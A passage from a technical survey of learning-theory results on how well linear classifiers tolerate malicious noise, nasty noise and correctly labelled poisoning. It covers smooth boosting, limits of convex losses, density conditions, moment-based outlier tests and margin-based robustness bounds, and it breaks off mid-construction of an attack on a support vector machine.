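Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, reaches the same tolerance by boosting weak classifiers that are each only slightly better than guessing. Corrupted examples are hard to fit, so in common boosters such as AdaBoost a few of them can end up with much of the weight. Servedio's SmoothBoost limits the weight of every example. For data in the unit ball, it works as follows:

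1. All m examples start with weight 1. In each round, the booster divides the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.
2. The weak learner computes the weighted average z of the vectors yᵢxᵢ and returns h(x) = ⟨z, x⟩/‖z‖. On clean data, every yᵢxᵢ has an inner product of at least γ with w*, so z does too, and its length is at least γ. This length is also the weighted average of yᵢh(xᵢ), which would be 0 for random guessing.
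3. For each example, the booster keeps a running sum of yᵢh(xᵢ) − θ over the rounds, where θ is about γ/8. The example's weight is 1 while the sum is negative and shrinks exponentially as the sum rises above zero.
4. The booster stops when the average weight, before division, falls below ε/4. It outputs the sign of the average of all the functions h. Any example on which this average has a margin of θ or less still has weight 1, so such examples make up less than ε/4 of the sample.

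The noise tolerance comes from the cap on weights. No example has a weight above 1, and the total weight in every round is at least εm/4, so no example's normalized weight exceeds 4/(εm), which is 4/ε times an equal share. If a fraction η′ of the sample is corrupted, the corrupted examples have at most 4η′/ε of the total weight in any round.

The weak learner can tolerate corrupted weight of up to γ/4. A corrupted yᵢxᵢ may have an inner product of −1 with w*, but at that level the inner product of z and w* is still at least γ/2. Boosting therefore succeeds if 4η′/ε ≤ γ/4, which means η′ ≤ εγ/16. To allow for samples with more corruption than average, Servedio assumes η ≤ εγ/32. With ε = γ = 0.1, this guarantees success at noise rates up to about 1 in 3,200, compared with the Kearns–Li limit of 1 in 11.

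Since an average of linear functions is linear, the output is a single linear classifier. It has a margin of at least θ on most of the sample, so by the usual margin bounds, on the order of 1/(εγ)² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (2020) makes the same scheme differentially private by adding random noise to the weak learner.

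Servedio also shows that no booster can lower the cap by more than a constant factor. A booster with a cap 64 times lower could learn a two-target problem, much like the one above, at a noise rate of 2ε, which would violate the Kearns–Li limit.

### Random hyperplanes

A weak learner with a larger advantage over guessing can withstand more corrupted weight, and so allows more noise. Long and Servedio found such a learner in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (2011), raising the tolerance to order εγ√log(1/γ) for γ below 1/7.

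The weak learner draws k random unit vectors, where k is about log(1/γ), and takes the majority vote of the corresponding linear classifiers. With probability 2⁻ᵏ, all k vectors are within 90° of w*. When this happens, each classifier labels any particular clean point correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/π. Because the k votes are independent, their majority is correct with probability exceeding 1/2 by order γ√k. The learner generates many such votes and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on weighted examples. The candidates do not depend on the data, so the adversary can influence only which one is selected.

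If k were much larger, 2⁻ᵏ would be too small for a polynomial number of attempts to suffice. The gain is therefore modest, as Long and Servedio say. The factor √ln(1/γ) is about 1.5 for γ = 0.1 and 2.6 for γ = 0.001. The final predictor is a vote among classifiers that are themselves votes, and Long and Servedio leave open whether a single linear classifier can do as well.

### Why convex losses do no better

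Minimizing the number of mistakes is computationally hard, so most practical learners minimize a convex surrogate loss. They choose the weight vector v with the smallest sum of φ(yᵢ⟨v, xᵢ⟩), where φ is a convex function that penalizes wrong answers, such as the logistic loss. Long and Servedio prove that no learner of this kind can tolerate malicious noise at a rate above order εγ. Their result covers any ε and γ up to 1/8, any sample size, and any differentiable φ that never increases and has a negative slope at zero. For each such choice, there is a problem with margin γ on which malicious noise at rate 16εγ almost always pushes the error above ε. Common regularizers, which penalize large weights, do not help.

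The bad dataset needs only two coordinates when the sample is large. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the noise rate is 1.6%, and a sample of 10,000 contains about:

| Point | Label | Number of examples | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | positive | 1,968 | clean |
| (0, 1) | positive | 7,872 | clean |
| (1, 0) | negative | 80 | adversary |
| (0, 1) | negative | 80 | adversary |

The target has weights of almost exactly (1, 0.01) and labels both clean points positive with margin 0.01. To get (0.01, 0) right, a classifier needs a positive first weight v₁. At v₁ = 0, the strength with which each example pulls on v₁ is proportional to its first coordinate. The clean examples pull v₁ upwards with a total strength of 1,968 × 0.01, or about 20, while the 80 corrupted examples at (1, 0) pull it downwards with a strength of 80. Because the loss is convex, its minimum is at a negative v₁ for every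 value of the second weight. The resulting classifier mislabels (0.01, 0), which has probability 0.2 under the clean distribution, so its error is at least 20%. (The corrupted copies of (0, 1) only ensure that the loss has a minimum.)

A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would avoid this error, since a positive v₁ misclassifies 80 of the first coordinate's examples and a negative v₁ misclassifies 1,968. The surrogate loss gives more influence to examples far from the boundary, and the adversary can place its examples there even under the margin assumption.

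### When the margin bound beats the dimension bound

Ignoring constants, εγ exceeds ε/n whenever γ is larger than 1/n. The table compares the noise rates for ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, again omitting constants except in the first row.

| Learner | Tolerance | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time, deterministic output | ε/(1 + ε) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Efficient, no margin assumption | ε/n | 0.001% | 0.001% |
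| Efficient, sample small enough to be clean | εγ² | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Perceptron or smooth boosting | εγ | 1% | 0.1% |
| Random hyperplanes with smooth boosting | εγ√ln(1/γ) | 1.5% | 0.2% |

A margin can improve noise tolerance even when it does not reduce the required sample size. For n = 10,000, margin-based sample bounds beat the general VC bound only if γ is above about 1/√n = 0.01, but noise tolerance improves once γ reaches 1/n = 0.0001.

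Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, still lists Long and Servedio's 2011 result as the state of the art for efficient learners that assume only a margin. Shen's algorithm tolerates a constant noise rate but requires conditions on how densely the data are distributed, in addition to a margin. Long and Servedio left open whether a margin alone permits a higher noise rate than their bound or whether computational hardness prevents it.

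### Is nasty noise harder to absorb?

A nasty adversary chooses which examples to replace, so it needs only half as much noise in the two-point problem. If (0, 1) has probability 0.1, the adversary can flip the label on half the copies of that example, or 5% of the sample, and the learner again sees both labels equally often. The following table gives the lowest errors that learners with unlimited data can guarantee in general, with values for η = 5%. The results for randomized prediction are Blanc's.

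| Noise | Deterministic classifier | Randomized prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 5.3% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 2.6% |
| Nasty, unknown distribution | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% |
| Nasty, known distribution | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |

Knowing the distribution helps a randomized learner because it can compare the training inputs with what it expects and detect where the adversary has added or removed examples. A clean unlabelled sample is enough for this. Blanc's method for this case is inefficient, but in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) give one that runs in polynomial time if it can call a procedure that finds the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements. For linear classifiers on Gaussian data, which have no margin, they need no such procedure, and their running time is polynomial in n for any fixed excess error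 τ, with an exponent of about 1/τ².

For efficient learners that must work for every distribution, the difference between malicious and nasty noise is small. To prove this, Blanc and colleagues treat nasty noise as removing a share η of the clean data and then adding the same amount of corrupted data. Removing data amounts to changing the input distribution, and the learner must work for the new distribution too. Malicious noise already covers the added data. If the learner has error ε on the data that remain, its error on the original distribution is at most ε(1 − η) + η, since it may be wrong on everything the adversary removed. The same step works under a margin assumption, because removing points cannot bring the others closer to the boundary.

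A more direct argument works for smooth boosting. The final classifier has a good margin on all but a fraction ε/4 of the received examples, however the adversary chose the corrupted ones. The clean sample differs from the received one in only about a fraction η of examples, and η is much smaller than ε. The classifier therefore has a good margin on nearly all of the clean sample, so smooth boosting tolerates nasty noise at a rate of order εγ.

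Blanc and colleagues prove the large gap for a fixed distribution using an artificial class in which some labels encode a secret key with an error-correcting code. A malicious adversary cannot remove a correct example, but it can add a copy with the opposite label. The learner can then detect from the contradiction that this bit is unreliable. A nasty adversary can replace the correct example, which changes the bit undetectably. Every codeword has few ones, so the nasty adversary can erase the key completely by changing them all to zeros.

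This gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output does not change when someone adds a point twice, once with each label. A malicious adversary can then imitate a nasty one by using one example to cancel a correct example and another to insert a false one. Any such algorithm that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c < 1/2, with almost the same error. Blanc and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no general conversion can achieve a constant c above 1/2.

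## Can a margin and dense data together absorb a constant share of corruption?

A margin and dense data together can absorb a constant share of corruption for some distributions, but the share proved so far is tiny. With a margin γ alone, the best known efficient learners tolerate malicious noise at a rate of εγ, up to a logarithmic factor, so they tolerate less corruption as the target error ε shrinks. If the clean data are also dense, meaning that few points are isolated from the rest in any direction, the tolerated rate no longer has to shrink with ε. With a change to the training method, it no longer has to shrink with γ either.

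### Slabs that hold a share of the data

Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, introduced the dense pancake condition. For a unit vector w and a clean example (z, y), the slab of half-width τ contains every labelled example (x, y′) for which y′⟨w, x⟩ is within τ of y⟨w, z⟩. Multiplying by the label makes the value positive for every correctly classified example, so one slab can include examples from both classes. A slab is ρ-dense if it contains at least a share ρ of the clean data. The condition requires that, for every direction w, all but a share β of the clean examples have a ρ-dense slab.

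In high dimensions, a thin slab can hold most of the data. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with 10,000 coordinates, each with standard deviation 0.01, so a typical input has length 1. In any direction, at least 99% of the inputs lie within about 0.03 of the centre. A slab of half-width 0.06 around any of these inputs contains all the others, so the condition holds with ρ = 0.99 and β = 0.01.

This Gaussian has no margin, because every hyperplane through its centre cuts it. But the condition still holds if we shift a distribution or mix several, though mixing k of them can divide ρ by k. So a cluster of positive examples on one side of a boundary and a cluster of negative ones on the other can have both a margin and dense slabs.

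The same reasoning applies to log-concave distributions, whose densities have concave logarithms. These distributions have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially, and they include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies. If each of the n coordinates has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, slabs with half-width of order log(1/β)/√n are dense.

### A balance of pulls

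Talwar's learner is essentially a standard support vector machine. It minimizes the total hinge loss over weight vectors w of length at most 1/γ, where each example (x, y) contributes max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩). An example with y⟨w, x⟩ below 1 pulls w in the direction yx, and an example above 1 exerts no pull. If the minimizing w is shorter than 1/γ, the pulls must cancel.

Suppose a share η of m examples in the unit ball is corrupted, and w misclassifies a clean point. Suppose also that the point's slab in the direction of w is ρ-dense, with τ ≤ γ/2.

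1. The misclassified point is on the wrong side of the boundary, so the clean examples in its slab are at most γ/2 on the right side. Since w has length at most 1/γ, they all have y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 1/2, and each of them pulls on w.
2. By the margin assumption, each of these pulls has a component of at least γ along the target's unit vector w*. There are at least ρ(1 − η)m such examples.
3. No other clean example pulls against w*.
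4. Each outlier pulls against w* with a strength of at most 1, so together they contribute at most ηm.

If ρ(1 − η)γ > η, the outliers cannot cancel the clean pull, which contradicts w being the minimum. If w has its maximum length, the pulls need to cancel only in directions perpendicular to w, and the same argument works with γ replaced by 0.87γ. Every clean point with a dense slab is therefore classified correctly, and the error is at most β.

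The tolerated corruption rate is of order γρ. For γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is about 4%, however small β is. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's limit of order εγ for convex losses, because the cluster that the learner misclassifies in their bad dataset can shrink with ε. The density condition rules this out by fixing ρ in advance.

The proof uses density only in the direction of the learned w, so someone with a clean validation set could check the condition after training. The margin also need not hold for all the clean data. If a share α violates it, those examples can be counted as outliers, and the total error is at most α + β. To guarantee that a sample satisfies the density condition when its distribution does, Talwar needs a number of examples proportional to n, or to about 1/γ² if the learner first projects the data onto random directions.

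An adversary that can only flip labels is much weaker than a malicious one, because it has to use inputs drawn from the data distribution, and these point in many different directions. With 10,000 coordinates, 100,000 flipped examples have a combined pull on the order of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. A malicious adversary can put 100,000 examples in one place, with a combined pull of 100,000. Talwar proves that the hinge loss withstands a constant share of flipped labels when the data come from a few log-concave clusters whose centres lie within a constant times γ of the origin, and γ is at least of order log(1/β)/√n.

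### Weights that limit the variance

Shen extends the constant rate to malicious noise by preventing the outliers from all pulling the same way. The learner first discards unusually long inputs. It then gives each remaining example a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

- The weights add up to at least (1 − ξ)m, where ξ is an upper limit on the corrupted share.
- For every unit vector w, the sum of qᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩² is at most s²m, where s² is slightly more than clean data would produce.

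Finally, it minimizes the hinge loss with these weights. Finding the weights takes polynomial time, even though the second condition covers infinitely many directions, because an eigenvalue calculation identifies the direction that violates that condition most.

Outliers stacked in one place produce a large variance in that direction, so they cannot all keep a high weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total pull of the weighted outliers is at most s√ξ·m in any direction, while the clean examples in a dense slab still have a pull of about ργm. Both s and γ can shrink like 1/√n as the dimension grows, so which pull is larger depends on how ρ compares with √ξ. Without the weights, the outliers' pull can be ξm, which does not shrink with the dimension, so Talwar's tolerance falls with γ.

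Shen's main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The clean inputs come from an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave distributions, each with variance at most 1/n in every direction.
- Their means lie within 2γ of the origin.
- The margin γ is at least 16 log(2/ε)/√n.
- The malicious noise rate is at most 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion.

The learner then reaches error ε with high probability. A second version of the theorem requires the means to lie far enough from the boundary that any finite clean sample has a margin with high probability. This requirement replaces the margin assumption on the data.

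The required margin grows as the target error ε shrinks. For a million coordinates, it is 0.085 for an error of 1% and 0.16 for an error of 0.01%. It grows because almost all clean points need dense slabs, and the slabs around the outermost points must reach back to the bulk of the data. When tails fall exponentially, that distance is about log(1/ε) standard deviations. Shen believes that running the algorithm inside a multi-stage procedure could lower the required margin to order 1/√n.

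### A constant, but a tiny one

The limit of 2⁻³² on η is so small mostly because the bound on the outliers' pull contains a square root. Under Shen's assumptions, the clean pull exceeds the outliers' pull if ρ ≥ 64√η. A mixture of 64 components guarantees only ρ = 1/256, so √η can be at most 1/16,384. This limits η to 2⁻²⁸, or about 1 in 270 million, and the theorem states the stricter 2⁻³². With two components, one for each class, the same inequality would allow η up to 2⁻¹⁸, or about 4 in a million.

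At ordinary dimensions, the older guarantees are stronger. With a margin of 0.085 and ρ = 1/256, Talwar's inequality allows a noise rate of about 1 in 3,500 for data in the unit ball. Servedio's smooth boosting, which does not require dense data, allows about 1 in 38,000 at a target error of 1%. Shen's rate is higher only when the margin is extremely small, so the theorem matters mainly because it shows that the tolerated rate need not go to zero. The theorem also requires an impractical number of examples, about 5 × 10¹⁶ for a million coordinates and a 1% error with 99% confidence. Shen made little effort to optimize the constants, but adds that this approach cannot bring the rate close to 1/2.

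Li describes two later papers that extend the result. Zeng and Shen's *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) considers targets that depend on only a few coordinates. It uses the same kind of variance test, with the same noise rate and form of margin requirement. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (Adhikari and Zeng, 2026) handles more than two classes. It removes outliers by pruning clusters and then minimizes an unweighted multiclass hinge loss.

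### Where outliers can hide

Li attributes the method's limit to the information its outlier test uses. A variance test uses only the second moments of the data, and an adversary can place its examples where they barely affect those moments.

Suppose the clean data have variance σ² in every direction and the test allows a variance of up to 2σ². An adversary that controls a share η of the m examples puts all of its examples at a distance of σ/√η from the centre in one direction. These outliers add η × σ²/η = σ² to the variance there, so the whole sample passes the test with every weight equal to 1. Their total pull is √η·σm. If η = 0.01%, the outliers sit 100 standard deviations from the centre. In a sample of a million, 100 of them pull as hard as 10,000 examples at one standard deviation.

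The general limit is the Christoffel function, which gives the largest probability that a distribution can place at a point c while matching the clean data's moments up to some order. If only the mean of 0 and the variance of 1 are fixed, this probability is 1/(1 + c²), which is about 1 in 10,000 at c = 100. If the third and fourth moments must also match those of a standard Gaussian, it falls to 1 in 50 million. Data analysts use the function to detect outliers, since a low value marks a point as unusual. Li uses it to measure how much corruption a test based on those moments can miss.

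Li constructs a mixture on which a learner cannot find better weights among those that pass the variance test. The clean data include two small clusters, one on each side of the centre at distance σ/√η, which together hold a share 2η of the sample. The adversary adds another share η drawn from the same clusters. The test depends only on the positions of the inputs, so it cannot distinguish the corrupted third of these examples from the rest. Even if the learner discards up to 2ηm examples, the remaining outliers have an average pull of at least √η·σm/3.

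This theorem limits how far a variance test can reduce the outliers' pull, but it does not show that the resulting classifier has a large error. The construction also needs a mixture of at least 1/η components, because each small cluster holds only a share η of the data, so it exceeds Shen's limit of 64 components once η is below 1/64. The simpler example, in which all weights equal 1, avoids this restriction. It shows that Shen's program may accept bad weights, but does not rule out finding better ones.

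### Higher moments and running time

Li's remedy is to bound the weighted average of ⟨w, xᵢ⟩^(2t) in every direction, for some t above 1. Outliers at 100 standard deviations with η = 0.01% add 10,000σ⁴ to the fourth moment, compared with 3σ⁴ for clean Gaussian data, so a fourth-moment test notices them at once. In general, the outliers' pull under such a test is at most of order

t·σ·η^(1−1/(2t))·m.

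For t = 1 this is the √η of the variance test, and as t grows the exponent approaches 1.

Higher moments take longer to check. For t = 1, an eigenvalue calculation finds the worst direction, but no comparably simple method exists for the fourth moment. Li's learner instead searches for a sum-of-squares certificate, which proves that the allowed bound minus the weighted average is never negative by writing it as a sum of squared polynomials in w. The search uses a matrix with one row for every product of t coordinates, and the running time grows like m^(O(t)).

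The table shows how this could change Shen's constant. It starts from the 2⁻²⁸ that the inequality above allows and applies Li's formula for higher t, assuming the other constants stay the same.

| Highest moment tested | Outliers' pull grows like | Tolerated noise rate | Rows of the matrix for 1,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | η^(1/2) | 1 in 270 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | η^(3/4) | 1 in 1 million | 500,500 |
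| 6 | η^(5/6) | 1 in 430,000 | 167 million |

Moving to the fourth moment brings most of the benefit. After about the twelfth moment, the factor t in the pull outweighs the better exponent, and the rate never exceeds about 1 in 280,000. This method cannot give a rate above ρ/4, whatever the constants, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ρ = 1/256.

These figures also require a bounded number of components. If a mixture has many small components far from the centre, its clean data can have a very large fourth moment, and a test that allows for this will miss more outliers. Li's two-cluster example has this problem. Li states that a fourth-moment test avoids the √η limit there, but the honest examples in the clusters inflate the fourth moment along with the corrupted ones. For small η, a test strict enough to remove the outliers would also discard those honest examples.

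Li gives a related explanation for the factor log(1/ε) in the margin. A learner that must prove from moments alone that the outermost slabs are dense needs either a wider margin or moments of order log(1/ε). For example, a distribution on the three points 0 and ±√3 can have the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian, so the learner cannot use those moments to prove that a slab farther out contains any data. Higher moments alone would not remove the factor, however, because a slab one standard deviation wide around a point in the outermost fraction ε of the data holds only about that fraction, so it fails the density condition whatever test the learner uses.

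All these barriers apply only to learners whose sole information about the clean distribution is a fixed set of moments, which they use once to assign weights. An efficient algorithm might do better by repeatedly filtering the data or by concentrating on a narrowing band around its current boundary. Li points to *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025), which reaches an error of 2η + ε by repeated filtering, without a margin but assuming Gaussian data.

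### How the error can fall below the noise rate

Shen's theorem allows an error far smaller than the noise rate η, provided the margin is large enough for that error. This doesn't contradict Li's lower bound of η/(2(1 − η)) on the expected error, because the two theorems concern different mixtures. Li's bound holds for log-concave mixtures with a margin and is about 0.5% for 1% noise.

The floor adapts the two-point example for malicious noise. The two targets disagree on a group of components instead of a single point, and the adversary balances the right and wrong labels there. This group holds a share η/(1 − η) of the clean data. In one direction, a slab around a disputed point contains only the disputed group, so its density is at most η/(1 − η). Shen's argument requires ρ to be greater than 4η. Talwar's inequality requires ρ to be greater than η/((1 − η)γ), which also exceeds η/(1 −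 η) for any margin below 1. When the slabs are as dense as these theorems require, the adversary cannot match the number of honest examples in any slab.

A log-concave component has convex support, so it cannot lie on both sides of a boundary with a margin, because it would have to cross the empty strip. Each target therefore gives every point in a component the same label, and two targets that disagree must disagree on at least one whole component. In an equal mixture of K components, that is a share of at least 1/K. The adversary can balance the labels on one component only if η/(1 − η) ≥ 1/K, which requires at least 99 components at 1% noise and more than four billion at Shen's rate of 2⁻³².

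With 64 components, the adversary succeeds once the noise rate η reaches 1/65, or about 1.5%. Li's construction then satisfies Shen's assumptions about the clean data, and every learner has an expected error of at least 1/128 for one of the two targets. The highest noise rate at which arbitrarily small error is possible under those assumptions is therefore between 2⁻³² and 1/65.

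## Does a margin protect a chosen test point from correctly labelled poison?

Blum and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, a margin protects most test points from correctly labelled poison, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the input dimension. They also proved that without a margin, no number of examples is enough in two or more dimensions. On clean data, a margin makes the required sample size independent of the dimension, so this attack removes the main benefit of large-margin learning.

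Blum and colleagues measure the margin as the full width of the empty strip around the target's boundary. In this section γ is that width, so every clean data point lies at least γ/2 from the boundary. As before, the data lie in a ball of radius 1.

### What the attackable rate measures

The attackable rate is the probability that adding correctly labelled examples to the training set could make the learner misclassify a random test point. A class is robustly learnable in this sense if, for every ε and δ, there is a finite sample size at which the rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the target and the distribution.

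The attackable rate is at least the error, because the attacker can choose to add nothing. If the learner always outputs a hypothesis from the class that fits its data, the attackable rate is also at most the probability of the region where some two hypotheses consistent with the clean sample disagree. Correctly labelled poison never rules out the target, so the target and the learner's output are both consistent with the clean sample, and the learner can err only where they disagree.

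The two interval learners from the first section show how widely rates can vary within these limits. In that example, any unseen point could still belong to a tiny positive interval, so the disagreement region has probability 1. The longest-interval learner has a rate of 1, the upper limit, while the shortest-interval learner never sees a positive example and has a rate of 0.

Suppose a deterministic learner's attackable rate tends to zero, however slowly, at a speed that holds for all targets and distributions. Blum and colleagues prove that the attackable rate and the learner's ordinary error must then both fall at least as fast as a constant times log(2/δ)/m. The error of many learners that simply fit their data exceeds this bound by a factor of log m.

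The proof uses the fact that additional correct examples never enlarge the set of attackable points, since the attacker could have added them anyway. Some region remains attackable after the first half of the sample. The examples in the second half that land in this region are a fresh sample from it and shrink it further. Repeating the argument turns any vanishing rate into one of order 1/m.

### Classes that need no margin

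The shortest-interval learner is safe because its positive region always lies inside the target's, and correctly labelled examples can only enlarge the learner's region. Poison therefore cannot cause new mistakes, though it may correct existing ones, so the learner's attackable rate equals its error.

The same method works for every intersection-closed class of finite VC dimension. In such a class, the inputs that two hypotheses both label positive are exactly the positive region of some third hypothesis. The learner labels an input positive only if every consistent hypothesis does. For boxes with sides parallel to the axes, this means outputting the smallest box that contains all the positive examples. If the class has VC dimension d,

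(21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/ε

examples are enough. Boxes in ten dimensions have d = 20, so about 4,900 examples guarantee an attackable rate of 10% with 95% confidence, even if the data touch the boundary.

Blum and colleagues give other classes that are robustly learnable without a margin:

- Classes of VC dimension 1 need only 2 ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or about 60 for the same ε and δ.
- Unions of at most k intervals on a line need a number of order (k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.
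- Classes with a finite star number are safe with any learner that outputs a consistent hypothesis from the class. The star number is the largest number of points for which some hypothesis h₀ has, for each point, a rival that differs from h₀ on that point and on none of the others. When it is finite, the disagreement region itself shrinks as the sample grows.

Linear classifiers in the plane have an infinite star number. If h₀ labels a whole circle negative, then for each point in any finite subset of the circle, another linear classifier labels only that point in the subset positive. An infinite star number does not rule out robust learning, since some classes of VC dimension 1 also have an infinite star number and are robustly learnable.

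Proper learners are more vulnerable here than in ordinary PAC learning. Take 1,001 points, and let each hypothesis label exactly one of them positive. The data are uniform over the 1,000 negative points. To attack an unseen negative point, the attacker adds all the other negative points, correctly labelled. A consistent proper learner must then label either the attacked point or the true positive as positive, and it cannot determine from the data which is correct. With up to 500 examples, the expected attackable rate is at least 25% for some target, although a learner allowed to label every point negative would make no mistakes on these data. No consistent proper learner can robustly learn a class that contains such a structure at every size. Linear classifiers do not contain it at every size, and they fail for a different reason.

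### Two tangent circles

The impossibility proof for linear classifiers is easiest to see in three dimensions. Let w be a random unit vector and C the circle of points x on the unit sphere with ⟨w, x⟩ = 1/2. The data are uniform on C. A coin toss decides whether the target labels C positive or negative, and the larger part of the sphere, where ⟨w, x⟩ < 1/2, gets the opposite label. All the data have the same label, so on clean data one example is enough to classify every test point correctly.

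The attacker wants the learner to misclassify a point x₀ on C that is not in the sample. It rotates each training point half a turn about the axis through x₀ and adds the result with the opposite label.

1. **The poison lies on a second circle.** The rotation leaves x₀ in place and carries C to another circle of the same size, C′, which touches C only at x₀.
2. **The poison is correctly labelled.** If x is a training point and x′ its rotated copy, then ⟨w, x′⟩ = ⟨x₀, x⟩ − 1/2. This is below 1/2 unless x = x₀, so x′ lies beyond C, where the target gives the opposite label.
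3. **The learner cannot tell the circles apart.** It sees equally many points on C with one label and on C′ with the other. It would see exactly the same data if C′ held the clean examples and C the poison, and the random choice of target makes both cases equally likely.

The point x₀ lies on both circles, and its correct label differs between the two cases. Any learner, even a randomized one, is therefore wrong about x₀ with probability 1/2. The argument applies to almost every test point at every sample size, so the expected attackable rate is at least 1/2.

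Blum and colleagues count points on the boundary as positive, so a negative C requires a small adjustment. They place the boundary a tiny distance beyond C, and the attacker skips any test point with a training example extremely close by. The share of such points approaches zero as that distance shrinks.

In the plane, the proof instead uses 2m points on a convex chain that starts almost parallel to the boundary and bends away from it, with the angle growing sevenfold at every step. A sample of m examples misses at least half of these points. To attack an unseen point, the attacker reflects the sample across a suitable line through that point, and the learner again cannot tell the original sample from its mirror image. The expected attackable rate is at least 1/64 for every m. However, the planar attack requires data very close to the boundary. For the attack to defeat a learner with ten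 examples, a chain of length 1 must start about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ from the boundary.

### Labelling small balls

With a margin, a learner can protect a test point by relying only on examples close to it. Blum and colleagues fix a set of balls of radius γ/2 that together cover the input space. To label a test point, the learner finds the ball containing it and copies the label of any training example there. If there is none, the learner guesses. Clean examples with different labels are at least γ apart, so they never share a ball, except in a borderline case.

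The sample must therefore put an example into nearly every ball that matters. Let k be the number of balls, and call a ball heavy if its probability is at least ε/k. The remaining balls together hold less than ε of the probability, so the learner can afford to lose them. A sample of size m misses a particular heavy ball with probability at most (1 − ε/k)^m, which is at most exp(−mε/k). The probability of missing any heavy ball is at most k times that, and it falls to δ when m = (k/ε) ln(k/δ). Blum and colleagues take k = (2/γ)ⁿ, where n is the number of coordinates, and obtain

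m = (2/γ)ⁿ/ε · (n ln(2/γ) + ln(1/δ)).

For n = 10, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) balls, and the formula gives about 177 million examples. On clean data with the same margin, a support vector machine (SVM) needs about 160 examples in any dimension for an expected error of 10%.

Even 177 million is too low, because it assumes a cover of (2/γ)ⁿ balls, the smallest number that could cover the unit ball by volume. The standard guarantee is a cover of (1 + 4/γ)ⁿ balls, which raises the required sample to about 870 billion.

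The second reason is that the margin condition restricts only the clean data, so poison can lie inside the margin. A ball of radius γ/2 that contains a clean positive point can extend across the boundary. An attacker can then place a correctly labelled negative example in the same ball, and the learner may copy its label. The published proof does not cover this case. Balls of radius slightly below γ/4 solve the problem, because a ball that contains a clean point then cannot reach the boundary. Halving the radius multiplies the smallest possible number of balls by 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten coordinates.

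A nearest-neighbour classifier gives the same protection without a fixed set of balls. Every point with the opposite label, including poison, lies across the boundary and so is at least γ/2 from a clean test point. If any training example is closer than that, the nearest one must have the correct label. The number of training examples needed depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the data, not the whole input space. For data near a two-dimensional surface, the number of balls grows roughly like 1/γ², however many coordinates the inputs have.

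### An exponential lower bound

For data spread over many dimensions, every learner needs exponentially many examples. Blum and colleagues prove this for γ = 1/8, n > 256 and any ε up to 1/16. For every learner, there is a distribution on which the expected attackable rate exceeds ε as long as

m ≤ exp((n − 1)/128)/(192ε).

At ε = 1/16 the bound gives the following numbers.

| Coordinates n | Sample size at which every learner still fails |
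|---|---|
| 257 | less than 1 |
| 1,000 | about 200 |
| 2,000 | about 500,000 |
| 5,000 | about 7.6 × 10¹⁵ |

With 1,000 coordinates, the lower bound has no practical effect. A width of 1/8 means a distance of 1/16 from the boundary, and at that distance the SVM's bound requires about 4,100 clean examples to reach an expected error of 1/16. The lower bound first exceeds that number at about 1,400 coordinates, and by 5,000 coordinates no realistic training set is large enough.

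The distribution puts a fraction 8ε of the data on half of a high-dimensional sphere and the rest on a single point that is always positive. A coin toss decides the label shared by all the data on the half-sphere, and the target's boundary runs parallel to the half-sphere's flat side, a short distance away. To attack a test point x₀ on the half-sphere, the attacker again creates a mirror image of the sample. It splits each training point into a component in the plane spanned by x₀ and the target's direction w* and a component perpendicular to that plane, then reflects the first across the line through x₀ and leaves the second unchanged.

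The reflected points lie on a second half-sphere that also contains x₀, and they have the opposite label. As with the circles, the learner cannot distinguish the real half-sphere from the reflected one, so it mislabels x₀ with probability 1/2.

The reflected points must land on the far side of the boundary for their labels to be correct. A training point can prevent this only if it has a noticeable component in the direction of x₀. In high dimensions few points do, since random directions are nearly perpendicular. The fraction of a sphere that extends more than 1/8 in a given direction is at most exp(−n/128). The sample must therefore grow like exp(n/128) to have a reasonable chance of containing one such point for a typical x₀, which explains the 128 in the bound.

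The lower bound does not show how the sample size should depend on γ, and it is far below the upper bound. For γ = 1/8 and 1,000 coordinates, the lower bound is 200 examples, while the covering formula gives more than 10¹²⁰⁰. Blum and colleagues leave the right dependence on γ open.

### One point against a support vector machine

Against an SVM, the attacker needs only one poison point. Blum and colleagues place most of the clean data at a single negative point, −w*, and spread the remaining share, 8ε, uniformly over the half of the unit sphere where ⟨w*, x⟩ ≥ 0, all labelled positive. The target's boundary is ⟨w*, x⟩ = −1/16, so γ is again 1/8.

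Let x₀ be a positive test point, and let v be the direction of x₀ once its component along w* has been removed. In high dimensions, x₀ is close to v, and almost every other positive point is nearly perpendicular to v. The attacker adds one negative example at

−0.125w* + 0.992v.

This point lies beyond the boundary, so its label is correct, and it is within 0.25 of x₀. Suppose no positive training example extends more than 1/8 along w* or v. Then the hyperplane

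⟨0.75w* − 0.66v, x⟩ + 0.416 = 0

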